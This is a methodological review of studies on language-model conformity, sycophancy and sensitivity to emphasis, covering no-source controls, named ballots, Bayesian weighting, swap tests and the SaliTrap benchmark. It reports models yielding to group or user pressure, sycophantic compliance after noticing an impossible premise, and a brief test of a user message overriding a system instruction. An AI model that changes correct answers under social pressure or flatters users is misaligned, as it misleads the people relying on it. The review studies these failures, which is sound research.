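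The zero for far words rests on 60 questions. If each counts as one observation, the upper limit on the share of similar questions where a model would follow the group is about 6%. The true limit is higher because the 60 questions share ten sentences. When neither option was the model's favourite, models sometimes chose a far word more often after the group had chosen it. For example, GPT-6 Sol never chose "full" over "sparse" for the gallery when alone, but did so 15% of the time after five participants had chosen "full".

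The results also do not contradict the 62.9% that Qu and colleagues found. Their models were much smaller and older, and many of their questions required reasoning, where a wrong option can look plausible. Giving small models the word test, or giving the frontier models difficult reasoning questions, would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the task.

Because plausibility affects conformity, a single conformity rate is also a poor basis for comparing models with people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* compares models' rates with that of Asch's 1951 subjects, who conformed on roughly 32% of critical trials. The same six frontier models could appear far more conformist than those subjects or not conformist at all, depending on which word the participants chose.

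Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. Their data make this worth testing, but they did not test it. Every trial was a new conversation, so no model took a second step from an answer it had already adopted.

Their experiment also has no condition that presents the word without the participants. The appendix gives only two prompts, one for the model alone and one that adds the participants' answers. With ten participants, the second prompt at once introduces a group, provides ten apparent judgements as evidence, and repeats the same word ten more times. The failure of the far words shows that repetition can't push a model toward every word, but repetition could still account for much of the shift toward a plausible one.

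## Separating social influence from repeated text and evidence

Most conformity tests cannot separate the effect of a speaker from the effect of the words, because a line such as "Person 1: The answer is B" contains both. Adding or removing a speaker also adds or removes a copy of the answer.

More elaborate measures can have the same flaw. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares a neutral prompt with one that adds an authoritative user or an agreeing group. Its "social emotional signal" is the resulting rise in the wrong answer's logit, the raw score from which a model computes a probability. Zhang and Chen attribute this rise to the social cue alone, but the social prompt also promotes a particular wrong answer, which could raise that answer's logit even if it were attributed to no one. Across 15 models, those that gave in more often to a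 single user also tended to give in more often to three agreeing agents, with a correlation of about 0.56. A general tendency to follow whatever answer appears in the prompt could produce that correlation without any social influence.

### Removing the speaker

Hu and Qu supply the missing comparison by keeping the answer and deleting the speaker. Each trial has four steps:

1. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the researchers record the probability of each option. The most likely option is its first answer.
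2. They pick a wrong option to push, normally the one that the model rated most likely.
3. They leave the first answer in the conversation and insert one block of six lines, each asserting the wrong option.
4. They ask the question again and record the new probabilities.

In the main comparison, only the source of the six lines changes. The no-source version repeats "The answer is B" under a neutral heading that mentions no person or group. The harmful revision rate in that condition is called the no-source rate. The source increment is the harmful revision rate with a named source minus the no-source rate.

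| Inserted text | Harmful revision rate | Source increment |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check, with no answer asserted | 10.3% | |
| Six lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% | |
| Six lines with no source | 66.5% | |
| Six numbered people | 57.4% | −9.1 points |
| Six named peers, such as "Alice: I'm fairly sure it's B" | 66.8% | +0.3 points |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | +12.9 points |

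The same data can produce very different estimates of conformity. A researcher who ran only the expert condition could report 79% conformity. Subtracting the plain re-ask rate would give 69 points, and subtracting the no-source rate would give 13 points. Only the last figure measures how much attributing the text to experts added. If the sources were numbered people instead of experts, a researcher who ran only that condition would report 57% conformity, even though the labels made the models less likely to switch than the text alone did.

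Naming a nonexistent option, such as "(E)" on a question with options A to D, produced a rate of 15.2%, lower than the rate for six neutral reminder lines. Text that looks like an answer is therefore not enough to make the models switch answers; they need a real option to switch to. Exact repetition matters little, since the rate was 65.9% when the researchers worded each of the six lines differently.

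The no-source rate was still 60.7% when the pushed answer was a randomly chosen wrong option, somewhat lower than with the most plausible wrong option. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match answers that were already plausible to the models.

The labels had similar effects when the six lines asserted the correct answer. The models corrected 63.1% of their initial mistakes when the lines had no source, 55.5% when they were attributed to numbered people and 78.4% when they were attributed to experts. So attributing the text to an expert panel made the models follow it more often, whether the text was right or wrong.

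### Interpreting the source increment

The averages conceal large differences between models. Numbered people raised the harmful revision rate in two models and lowered it in four:

| Model | No source | Numbered people | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1% | 42.6% | 63.7% |
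| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% |

An increase in percentage points is also smaller when the no-source rate is already high. The expert panel raised the rate of harmful revisions by similar amounts in Qwen2.5-7B (3.6 points) and Mistral (2.7 points), but it multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 1.85 in Qwen, from 11.2 to 20.7, and by only 1.12 in Mistral. Researchers who compare models should also report the odds ratio.

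Subtracting the no-source rate also does not separate the switches caused by the text from those caused by social influence. Some increments are negative, which could not happen if naming a speaker only added switches to those the text produced alone. The speaker label evidently changes how the model uses the text, so the increment is best read as the effect of adding that label to that text.

The expert condition combined two changes, putting the word "Expert" on each line and introducing the lines as the answers of a panel of professors. On questions where the model's initial confidence was below 0.9, the word alone added 1.9 points and the introduction added a further 8.8.

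The increment may also depend on the multiple-choice format. Hu and Qu repeated the test on two models with the options hidden. The no-source rate was 75.4%, only 26.5 points above the rate for a plain re-ask, so asking again was enough to turn about half of the correct answers wrong. The expert panel added just 2.1 points.

All six models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Each test involved a single round of pressure, and most used multiple-choice questions. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested far more capable models, but every condition included a speaker, so the no-source rate of frontier models is still unknown.

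### Whether the text works as evidence

Even without a speaker, the text may lead the model to choose B because the model treats it as evidence, perhaps as a hint from whoever wrote the prompt, or because the words make B a more likely continuation.

Hu and Qu tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by keeping six identical lines and changing one clause about where they came from. The harmful revision rate was 97.0% with no stated origin, 91.5% for a person, 85.3% for a database, 98.7% for an expert and 98.9% for a retrieved reference. It was 52.0% when the clause called the text an unrelated random string, 45 points lower than with no stated origin. Because the asserted words were the same, the clause must have changed how the models used them, which favours the evidence explanation.

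But a random string should have no influence, and 52.0% is far above the 11.3% that six neutral lines produced in the same two models on the same datasets. Either the models did not fully treat the string as random, despite the label, or part of the effect comes from the words regardless of their value as evidence.

Another test separates the number of assertions from the number of speakers. The researchers gave the same two models either one unattributed line repeated several times or the same number of lines from people with different names.

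| Lines asserting the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bare line repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Different named speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

One unattributed line had a larger effect than any number of named speakers, which would not be expected if the models were counting votes. Repetition did not create the no-source effect, because a single line was enough and further copies weakened it. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like tampering. The absolute rates need caution, since six unattributed lines produced 74.7% here and 97.0% in the test of origins, with the same models and datasets. Something in the surrounding wording must account for the difference.

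Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that when sources disagree, models prefer claims from the more credible source, but that repeating a claim from the less credible source can reverse this preference. Instructions in the prompt did not sufficiently correct the effect of repetition.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By the formula for repeated trials, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). A model that treats ten agreeing models as if they were independent is overreacting, even if it is right to count their agreement as evidence.

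Some models take account of reports' shared origin when the prompt states it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on news reports about invented people, so that they could not rely on prior knowledge. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and the 14-billion-parameter phi4, accepted many more false claims when there were three reports instead of one. A note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story did not change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note and also distinguished identical reports from reworded ones. Results from small models may therefore not carry over to larger ones.

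A model's own account does not show which explanation is right. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify a harmful change made with no source, 95.0% of the replies gave reasons based on the subject matter of the question. Another 2.9% cited people or a consensus that the prompt did not mention.

### Changing who can see the answer

Hu and Qu attribute most of the effect to informational influence. However, their speakers could not reward or punish the model, so the design gave normative influence little chance to appear. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) kept the peers' answers fixed and changed the audience.

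Each model was told that it was one of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It was given a private preference for one fruit and told that the colleagues it had asked, four in the main results, preferred the other. The test was also run with the fruits swapped. The two versions of the prompt differed in one sentence, which made the ballot either secret or named, with every named vote visible to the group.

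Four of the six models followed their peers more often under the named ballot. GPT-5.1 barely responded to it but did respond when the researchers added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B showed no conformity in any of these conditions. The peers' opinions were identical under both ballots, so neither the repeated text nor the evidence in those opinions can explain the difference. No comparison in Hu and Qu's study can rule out both explanations.

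The result still does not show that models want approval. A model trained on human writing may have learned that people in such meetings go along with colleagues who can see their votes, and may continue the scene accordingly. That would be a response to the social setting, which would justify using "normative influence" to describe the model's behaviour but not to explain its motives.

The design also has practical weaknesses. The prompts that Bito and colleagues publish all concern the same fruit. They ran each condition 120 times, but at a temperature of 0 for three models and 0.1 for two others, so most of the repeats probably duplicated one another. The effective sample may be close to two prompts, one for each direction. Running both ballots without any peers' opinions would also help, because it would show whether a named ballot alone makes a model abandon its assigned preference,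 without any influence from peers.

Their other manipulations change more than the social stakes. To suggest a continuing relationship, the researchers described the peers as regular teammates the model had worked with before. In the comparison condition, they described them as temporary collaborators it had never met. Conformity rose in four models, but a familiar teammate may also be a better guide to what the group would like, so the rise could reflect trust as well as pressure to stay on good terms.

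Bito and colleagues also looked for two separate mechanisms inside Llama 3.1 70B. They computed how the model's internal activations (the numbers it produces while processing a prompt) changed with the named ballot, and how they changed when the peers had inspected the room. The two changes pointed in different directions up to about the 25th layer, but any two sentences with different meanings might produce the same result. A useful control would check that two wordings of the same manipulation change the activations in similar directions.

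### Changing how credible the source is

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied the source's credibility. They asked four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions and added a sentence saying that one to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. For each question, they chose at random whether that answer was right.

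When nine respondents were all wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer at these rates:

| Questions | Experts | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The friend label had about the same effect as the language-model label. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, the models got 10–12% of questions wrong when answering alone, so the language-model label added only about 5 points and the expert label about 25.

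In a second experiment, an expert and a language model gave opposite answers, so each answer appeared once in the text. When models changed their original answer on reading comprehension, they moved to the expert's side 91.2% of the time. When a friend replaced the expert, they moved to the friend's side only 39.8% of the time. The models rarely changed their answers (7.1% of cases with an expert and 4.1% with a friend), but the comparison shows that the label itself has an effect.

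Bajaj and Tiganj point out that nobody in their prompts could approve of the model or embarrass it. They conclude that the models learned a heuristic that treats "expert" as a sign of strong evidence, or learned to comply with cues that call for deference. They also call the reported answers uninformative because half of them were wrong. But the model sees only a single prompt, not the whole set of questions, so it is reasonable for it to trust nine unanimous experts.

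The measurements for Llama 3.3 70B allow a rough check on whether it trusted the experts too much. When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the model's log-odds shifted toward that answer by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. If the experts are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 2.4, which is the correct update if each is right 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% when the answers come from other language models and 56% when they come from friends. These levels of trust are not excessive, although the calculation assumes that respondents are independent and that the model's token probabilities reflect its actual confidence.

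Two other studies give some support to the emphasis on credibility. *LLMs Trust Their Own* varied whether the model shared the majority's standing, which seems to have mattered less than the majority's credentials. When the majority had no credentials, sharing its standing never raised conformity above the rate for peers without identity labels. When the majority had credentials, conformity stayed high whatever the model's standing.

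*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that eight models followed a stated norm 80–88% of the time at every level of authority, with no steady increase from casual remarks by peers to an executive mandate. If fear of consequences drove the behaviour, the mandate should have had more effect. But rates this high left little room for a difference. A version that stated the norm without attributing it to anyone would show how much the authority added.

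These findings are compatible with Bito and colleagues' results. A credibility label changes how strongly an answer counts as evidence, while a named ballot changes who will see the vote. A model can respond to both changes, and neither experiment measures the size of the effect studied in the other.

### Stating how accurate everyone is

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts an economics experiment on information cascades, in which people see a private clue and other people's decisions before making their own. In the medical version, the model read one symptom that pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, then the diagnoses of one to three clinicians, human or AI, who were also right 66.7% of the time. The model then gave its own diagnosis and its confidence.

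Because the accuracies are known, the researchers could calculate how much each clue should count. They estimated a weight for the private clue and for each adviser, where 1 matches Bayes' rule. The last column below shows the accuracy that would justify the human advisers' weight.

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight of private clue | Weight of each human adviser | Implied adviser accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
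| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

The nine models gave human and AI advisers nearly the same weight. They gave advisers too much weight in the legal task, where the evidence was weakest, and Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward normative-like conformity.

The implied accuracies suggest that the models may have misjudged the advisers' accuracy rather than conformed. A weight of 1.55 is a small error in these terms, equivalent to treating a 55% adviser as a 58% adviser. Across the tasks, the models behaved as if advisers were right about 60% of the time and adjusted too little for the figures in the prompt. That would make them overweight weak advisers and underweight strong ones even without conformity. It does not explain why they gave the private clue less weight than the advisers in the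 legal task, but they may have treated experienced lawyers as more accurate than the stated 55%.

Accuracy also varied with the scenario, since only the legal task used 55%. Testing every accuracy level in every scenario would separate their effects. Giving the advisers too much weight departs from Bayes' rule, but the researchers never varied the consequences of dissent or who would see the decision, so the result does not identify normative influence as the cause.

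### Separating justified updating from yielding to pressure

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user rather than with a group. It creates the same ambiguity, because a user's opinion can be evidence as well as pressure. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with three versions of each question. The first contains the evidence but no opinion, the second adds that a named third party expects a certain outcome, and the last replaces the third party with "I". Comparing the model's answers to the last two versions estimates the added effect of the opinion being the user's.

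Changes are given in log-odds. For GPT-4o-mini, the total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion was 0.398, but 0.323 of it already appeared when the opinion was attributed to a third party, and attributing it to the user added 0.075. For Llama 3.2 3B, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, and attributing it to the user added 0.624, enough to raise a belief from 50% to 65%. Without the third-party condition, the two models would have looked similarly sycophantic.

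The comparison assumes that a user and a stranger with a common first name deserve equal trust. But a user may know facts about the situation that the prompt leaves out, and in that case the model is justified in updating more toward the user's view than toward the stranger's.

BASIL also measures whether the resulting belief is consistent. The researchers ask the model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence both if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief that follows. The Bayesian error is the difference between this calculated belief and the model's stated one. The measure doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works for moral questions.

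A model can yield to social pressure even as its error shrinks. Suppose its own estimates imply a probability of 70%, but it states 60%, and the user's opinion moves it to 68%. The error falls from 10 points to 2, although the user supplied no new facts. If the model had started at 80%, the same 8-point increase would have raised the error from 10 points to 18. Atwell and colleagues report rising errors where a model had already overshot and then moved further toward the user, but this follows from the definition of error. Studies should therefore report the change in belief and the change in error separately.

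*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varies evidence and pressure independently. In a healthcare scenario, for instance, the proposition might be that a patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence is a relevant clinical fact, and the pressure is a request that adds no clinical facts, made by someone with a stake in the decision. The control for the evidence is a similar but uninformative detail, and the control for the pressure is a neutral mention of the same person.

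Suppose a model gives the proposition a probability of 40% with both controls, 65% with the evidence alone, 50% with the pressure alone and 72% with the evidence and pressure together. The evidence adds 25 points without the pressure and 22 with it, an average of 23.5. The pressure adds 10 points without the evidence and 7 with it, an average of 8.5. A test that introduced the evidence and pressure together would measure only the total rise of 32 points.

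Guo and Cui applied the method to 36 scenarios. When Qwen3-8B chose between opposing the proposition, supporting it and being uncertain, evidence had more effect than pressure (0.35 against 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1). When the model recommended an action, evidence had almost no effect (−0.04) and pressure had an effect of 0.18. The same model can therefore appear responsive to evidence or susceptible to pressure, depending on the form of the answer.

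The choice of control condition can reverse the sign of the measured effect of pressure. For Qwen's choices, the effect was −0.13 when the neutral stakeholder also encouraged careful attention to the evidence, and 0.08 with a stakeholder who gave no such advice. A control that improves the model's reasoning hides the effect of pressure, so researchers should check what the control does by itself.

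An average effect near zero can also result from movements in opposite directions that cancel out. In a smaller test of 12 scenarios, an instruction to resist pressure lowered Gemma3-12B's average movement toward the requested conclusion by 9 points but increased the total size of its movements by 7 points. Some of its answers began to move away from whatever the stakeholder wanted, which is still a response to the stakeholder.

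### Conditions a conformity study should report

Hu and Qu recommend reporting the plain re-ask, the no-source rate, the named-source rate and the difference between those two rates. For studies that vary the number of sources, they also recommend comparing repeated lines with distinct speakers. The neutral text and correct-answer conditions below also come from their design. The last two rows apply only to stronger claims.

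| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ask again with no new information | How often answers change by themselves |
| Add neutral text of the same length | The effect of extra text |
| Assert the answer with no speaker | The no-source rate |
| Assert it in the same words with a named source | The source increment, after subtracting the no-source rate |
| Repeat one line, or give the same number of lines to different speakers | Whether the number of speakers matters |
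| Run the no-source and named-source conditions with the correct answer | Whether the source also helps the model correct mistakes |
| State each source's accuracy | Whether the model gives the source too much weight |
| Make the answer public or private, with and without the peers' opinions | Whether the social setting changes how far the model follows its peers |

Every condition should use the same questions, the same pushed answer and the same rule about whether the model can see its first answer. Researchers should report results separately for each model, because in Hu and Qu's data the same label raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful revision rate by 9 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 31.

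## Measuring the overweighting of emphasised information

Emphasising part of a prompt can favour an answer without adding any evidence for it. "The X-ray found a FAULT" reports the same result as "the X-ray found a fault". If a model is more inclined to call a part faulty after reading the capitals, it may be giving the result too much weight. To find out, a researcher has to change only the prominence of the result and know how much weight the result deserves.

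### What researchers call salience

Emphasis can be typographic, such as capitals, bold type or a heading, or verbal, such as "important" or "focus on this". A text model receives typographic emphasis only as tokens. Bold type usually appears as asterisks around a word, and a word in capitals often splits into different tokens from the same word in lower case.

The position of Ni's note, another kind of prominence, changed how often it misled a model. Hu and Qu directly varied repetition, which also makes a claim prominent.

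Vivid or numerical detail also stands out, but it is hard to add without changing the evidence. For example, "a crack 14 millimetres long" contains more information than "a crack". Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, added sentences modelled on availability and confirmation bias to the ends of prompts and found lower accuracy in four models, including GPT-4. Each added sentence brought new content as well as prominence, so the drop does not show the effect of prominence alone.

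Some researchers use "salience" to mean whatever a model treats as important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and counted information as salient if it still appeared in the shorter summaries. For reports of clinical trials, 10-word summaries usually kept the condition being treated, while the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. These choices were consistent across runs. They show what a model prioritises, but not whether it gives anything too much weight, because nobody has established how much of a summary each fact should take up.

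In *Expect the Unexpected?*, Lin and Zeldes (2026) apply a similar idea to the people and things mentioned in a text, scoring each from 0 to 5 by how many of five summaries include it. Mentions of the salient ones had surprisal about 0.1 standard deviations higher. The relationship changed sign in a regression that also included each mention's length, its position and whether it contained other mentions, so a salient item is not necessarily a surprising one.

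A saliency map, by contrast, describes the model's internal computation. It colours the words of a prompt by how strongly they affect the model's output, or by their attention weights, the numbers that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found that a word can stand out on such a map without any reliable change in the answer. The researchers put the part of a text that held the correct answer in capitals and the rest in lower case. In every text model they tested that did not reason before answering, attention shifted toward the capitals, but accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

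Asking a model what stands out cannot replace measuring its behaviour. In the summarisation study, models' ratings of each topic's importance did not match what their summaries kept. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for emphasis in speech. When researchers asked models which words a reader would stress, the answers were far less accurate than predictions from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations.

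### Swapping the emphasis

The cleanest test gives the model two equally diagnostic cues that point in opposite directions, then swaps the emphasis between them. Suppose a machine part has a 50% chance of being sound. A vibration test and an X-ray are each right 75% of the time, whether the part is sound or faulty. The vibration test indicates that the part is sound, and the X-ray indicates that it is faulty. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so they cancel and the probability that the part is sound remains 0.50.

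The researcher runs the prompt twice, with a different result in capitals each time:

| Result in capitals | Probability that the part is sound | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration test: sound | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| X-ray: faulty | 0.35 | −0.62 |

The emphasis effect is half the difference between the two log-odds:

emphasis effect = (0.85 − (−0.62)) / 2 = 0.73

The difference is halved because moving the capitals from the X-ray to the vibration test takes the advantage away from one result and gives it to the other. Each result should carry a weight of ln 3, or 1.10, in log-odds, so the capitals add two thirds of a cue's proper weight and multiply the odds in favour of the emphasised result by about 2.1.

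The average of the two log-odds, 0.11, is the model's leaning toward the vibration test's result, whichever result is in capitals. The model may give more weight to vibration tests, or assign a higher probability to the word "sound". A researcher who ran only the first prompt would have mistaken this leaning for part of the emphasis effect. Averaging the two probabilities would have given 0.525, and the researcher might have concluded that the model weighed the evidence almost perfectly.

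The test also needs to control for position. Suppose the later of the two results gains 0.30 in log-odds just because it comes later. If the researcher always puts the capitals on the later result, the test gives an emphasis effect of 1.03 instead of 0.73. The researcher can separate the two effects by using four prompts that combine both orders of the results with both placements of the capitals.

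The swap cannot show whether the capitals raise the weight of one result or lower the weight of the other. It gives the same answer if the emphasised result counts for 1⅔ cues and the plain one for 1, or if the emphasised result counts for 1 and the plain one for ⅓. Prompts that contain a single result, with and without capitals, can distinguish the two cases.

A model that writes out its reasoning may multiply the likelihood ratios, 3 and 1/3, and answer 50% every time. This shows that the capitals did not disturb its arithmetic, but most real prompts state no likelihoods. To test judgement without them, the researcher can leave out the accuracy figures and choose pairs of cues that shift the model's answer equally far when each appears alone in plain type. The researcher then expresses the emphasis effect as a share of the weight the model gives a plain cue, because the correct weight is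 unknown.

### When emphasis is a message

The swap test shows that emphasis has an effect, but not that the effect is a mistake. Writers use capitals to mark what they think matters, so following emphasis can be reasonable. In the example, the capitals multiplied the odds by 2.1. That would be the correct update if the capitalised result turned out to be right in about 68% of such cases, because 0.68/0.32 is about 2.1.

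Adding the sentence "A computer chose at random which result to print in capitals" to the prompt makes the capitals uninformative, so they should have no effect. If the measured effect falls from 0.73 to 0.20, most of the original effect depended on the capitals seeming meaningful, and the remaining 0.20 is overweighting.

Models may ignore such a sentence, as GPT-4 largely did in Brucks and Toubia's test. To check for this, a third version of the prompt can include the sentence "The engineer put the result she trusts more in capitals." If the emphasis effect is larger with this sentence than with the one about the computer, the model is using the explanation. If the effect is 0.73 with both sentences, the model is overweighting the capitals in the random version, but perhaps because it disregards explanations of formatting in general.

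*PrivacySkills* (2026) reversed sensitivity labels to test whether agents respond to a label's content or only to its presence. The agents were told to protect privacy and could get information from different sources. The rate at which they turned to a confidential source was 28.9% with the instruction alone and 14.9% with correct labels as well. When the researchers swapped the two ends of the label scale, the rate rose to 33.8%. It would have stayed low if the labels had merely reminded the agents of privacy, so the agents were responding to the labels' content.

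Verbal emphasis almost always changes the message. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that grade other systems' work by adding a note about the work to their prompts. The note's effect grew steadily as the wording went from "might" to "definitely", and was larger when the note came from a domain expert than when it came from an earlier model judge. "Definitely" makes a stronger claim than "might", so its larger effect may be justified. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

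### Capitals and urgent wording

There is only weak evidence that models are more likely to follow instructions written in capitals. The blog post *Does SHOUTING at LLMs help?* describes an informal test in which a system message told each model to reply only with "42" and the user told it to ignore that and give the date. Putting the user's message in capitals made the better models follow it about 2–3% more often. Each model had only ten trials, so one changed reply moves its rate by 10 percentage points, and the post calls the data weak. The models it names, such as o3-mini and Grok 3 Beta, are also old.

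Dillitzer and colleagues ran larger experiments, on nine text models and four that also read images. They changed only letter case and included the reverse condition, with the surrounding text in capitals and the answer in lower case. They also tried alternating case, as in "wRoNg", which stands out but is not a conventional way to mark importance. Attention shifted toward text in this format too, but accuracy could fall. Alternating case is a useful control for the unusual tokens that capitals produce.

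These experiments mainly measure whether emphasis helps a model find an answer, rather than whether it misleads the model. Capitalising the correct answer can improve accuracy because the model reads the relevant passage better, or because it picks whatever is in capitals. Capitalising one wrong option would distinguish these explanations, since only a model that picks whatever is in capitals would then do worse. Dillitzer and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced the shift in attention, so researchers should test a model with and without written reasoning.

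Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, came closest to the swap test for verbal emphasis. They gave five open models two conflicting instructions, such as arguing that remote work improves productivity and arguing that it reduces it. They put a short phrase, such as "Make this the sole focus right now", before one instruction and tested every pair in both orders. A judge model recorded whether the response followed the instruction with the phrase, the other one, both or neither. Without a phrase, models usually tried to satisfy both, so a phrase could shift them towards or away from the instruction it preceded. The researchers also tested nonsense phrases to control for added length.

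The phrases affected which instruction the models followed, and the ranking of 13 types of phrase was similar in all five models. The phrase always came before the second instruction, because its effects varied about nine times as much there. The results may therefore overstate the effect of emphasis in other positions.

They also describe influence, not overweighting. Conflicting instructions have no likelihood ratios, so there is no correct balance between them. A model that drops the other instruction after reading "Make this the sole focus right now" is doing what the user asked. The same shift after "I've been patient and understanding with you" is harder to justify, so comparing the two kinds of phrase is more informative than averaging over all 400 phrases the researchers wrote.

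### Position and format

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of four families of cognitive bias. One family, "Information Processing & Salience", covers cases where the form of information distorts a judgement independently of its content. The main measure is how often a model's choice between two items changes when the items are swapped. The choice changed in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B.

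The baseline for these figures is 50%, the rate at which a model picking at random would change its choice. A model that always picked the first item would change its choice in 100% of cases. A rate of 56% may therefore reflect a moderate preference for one position, or near-indifference between items of similar quality. The share of changes that favour the first item would help distinguish these explanations, because random choices would favour each position equally.

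Another of the benchmark's families, which covers biases that arise from training, also includes a measure of position bias. On opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77–79% of the time, against 36.8% expected by chance. Prompts intended to reduce bias improved the score on this measure by 40.5 points, but changed the corresponding score in the salience family by only −0.9 points. Such a large difference between two versions of the same behaviour is odd, and suggests that the type of task matters more than the family name.

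The score is 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of answers that go to the first option. This is flawed because the score is perfect when p is 0.5, but a model with no position preference would have a p of 0.368 and score only 0.74. The reported improvement is also the difference between a neutral prompt and one that encouraged the bias, so it may partly measure how much the second prompt increased the bias.

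Huang and colleagues also reduced the bias score by 26–32% by altering the models' internal activations, but this does not show that prominence causes the behaviour the score measures.

Formatting can affect a model's performance even when it emphasises nothing. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports a 30.44% drop in performance when answer options were labelled with Roman numerals instead of ordinary ones. A comparison between a plain prompt and a heavily formatted one may therefore measure this general disruption along with the effect of emphasis. The swap test avoids most of this problem because both of its prompts contain one result in capitals and one in plain type.

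### SaliTrap and tasks that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark with "salience" in its full title, concerns details that distract a model from an unstated requirement. In its opening example, a user wants to wash a car and asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there.

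The SaliTrap benchmark contains 1,145 requests with an impossible premise. The average request contains six numbers. In one, a shopper has 320 amusement-park tokens and wants to pay for groceries with 28 of them. The prompt includes the tokens' face value, the price of the groceries and a discount, and the question is how much the shopper owes. The correct response is that the supermarket will not accept the tokens. Other requests involve carrying sand in an open funnel, or studying the day after tomorrow to improve the result of a past exam.

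A judge model gives each response one of five labels:

| Label | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Strict Pass | Identifies the problem immediately and declines the task |
| Sycophantic Compliance | Identifies the problem early but completes the task anyway |
| CoT Hijacked | Works through the numbers and notices the problem only later |
| Hard Fail | Completes the task without raising the problem |
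| Refusal | Declines without showing that it understands the problem |

Only a Strict Pass counts as avoiding the trap. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided it in 54.8% of cases, and eight models avoided it in fewer than 30%. The 12 models do not include the newer ones that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested for conformity.

The researchers acknowledge that these rates do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because they kept a request only if a model had failed it. When a model passed a naturally worded request, another model rewrote it to hide the problem better. The researchers then kept up to five of the failed versions of each scenario, using a score that favoured more severe failures.

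The selection also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were used to find failures, and all four are among the 12 models in the results. Since each request had caused one of these four to fail, their scores are probably too low relative to the others'.

### What the SaliTrap labels count

A response that says "Supermarkets don't accept these tokens, but if yours did, you would owe 250 yuan" counts as Sycophantic Compliance, and therefore as a failure. Many users would find it a good answer. Counting every response that identifies the problem early changes the ranking:

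| Model | Strict Pass | Sycophantic Compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 67.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 66.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 32.6% |

GLM-5.1's score goes from half that of Claude Opus 4.7 to slightly above it. The large difference between them is in what they do after noticing the problem, and this has little to do with whether numbers distracted them from it.

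Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap. They divided the number of Sycophantic Compliance cases by the total of Sycophantic Compliance and CoT Hijacked cases, which leaves out the Strict Pass cases, where the model recognised the trap and declined. With those included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 56% of the cases where it recognised the trap, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 17%.

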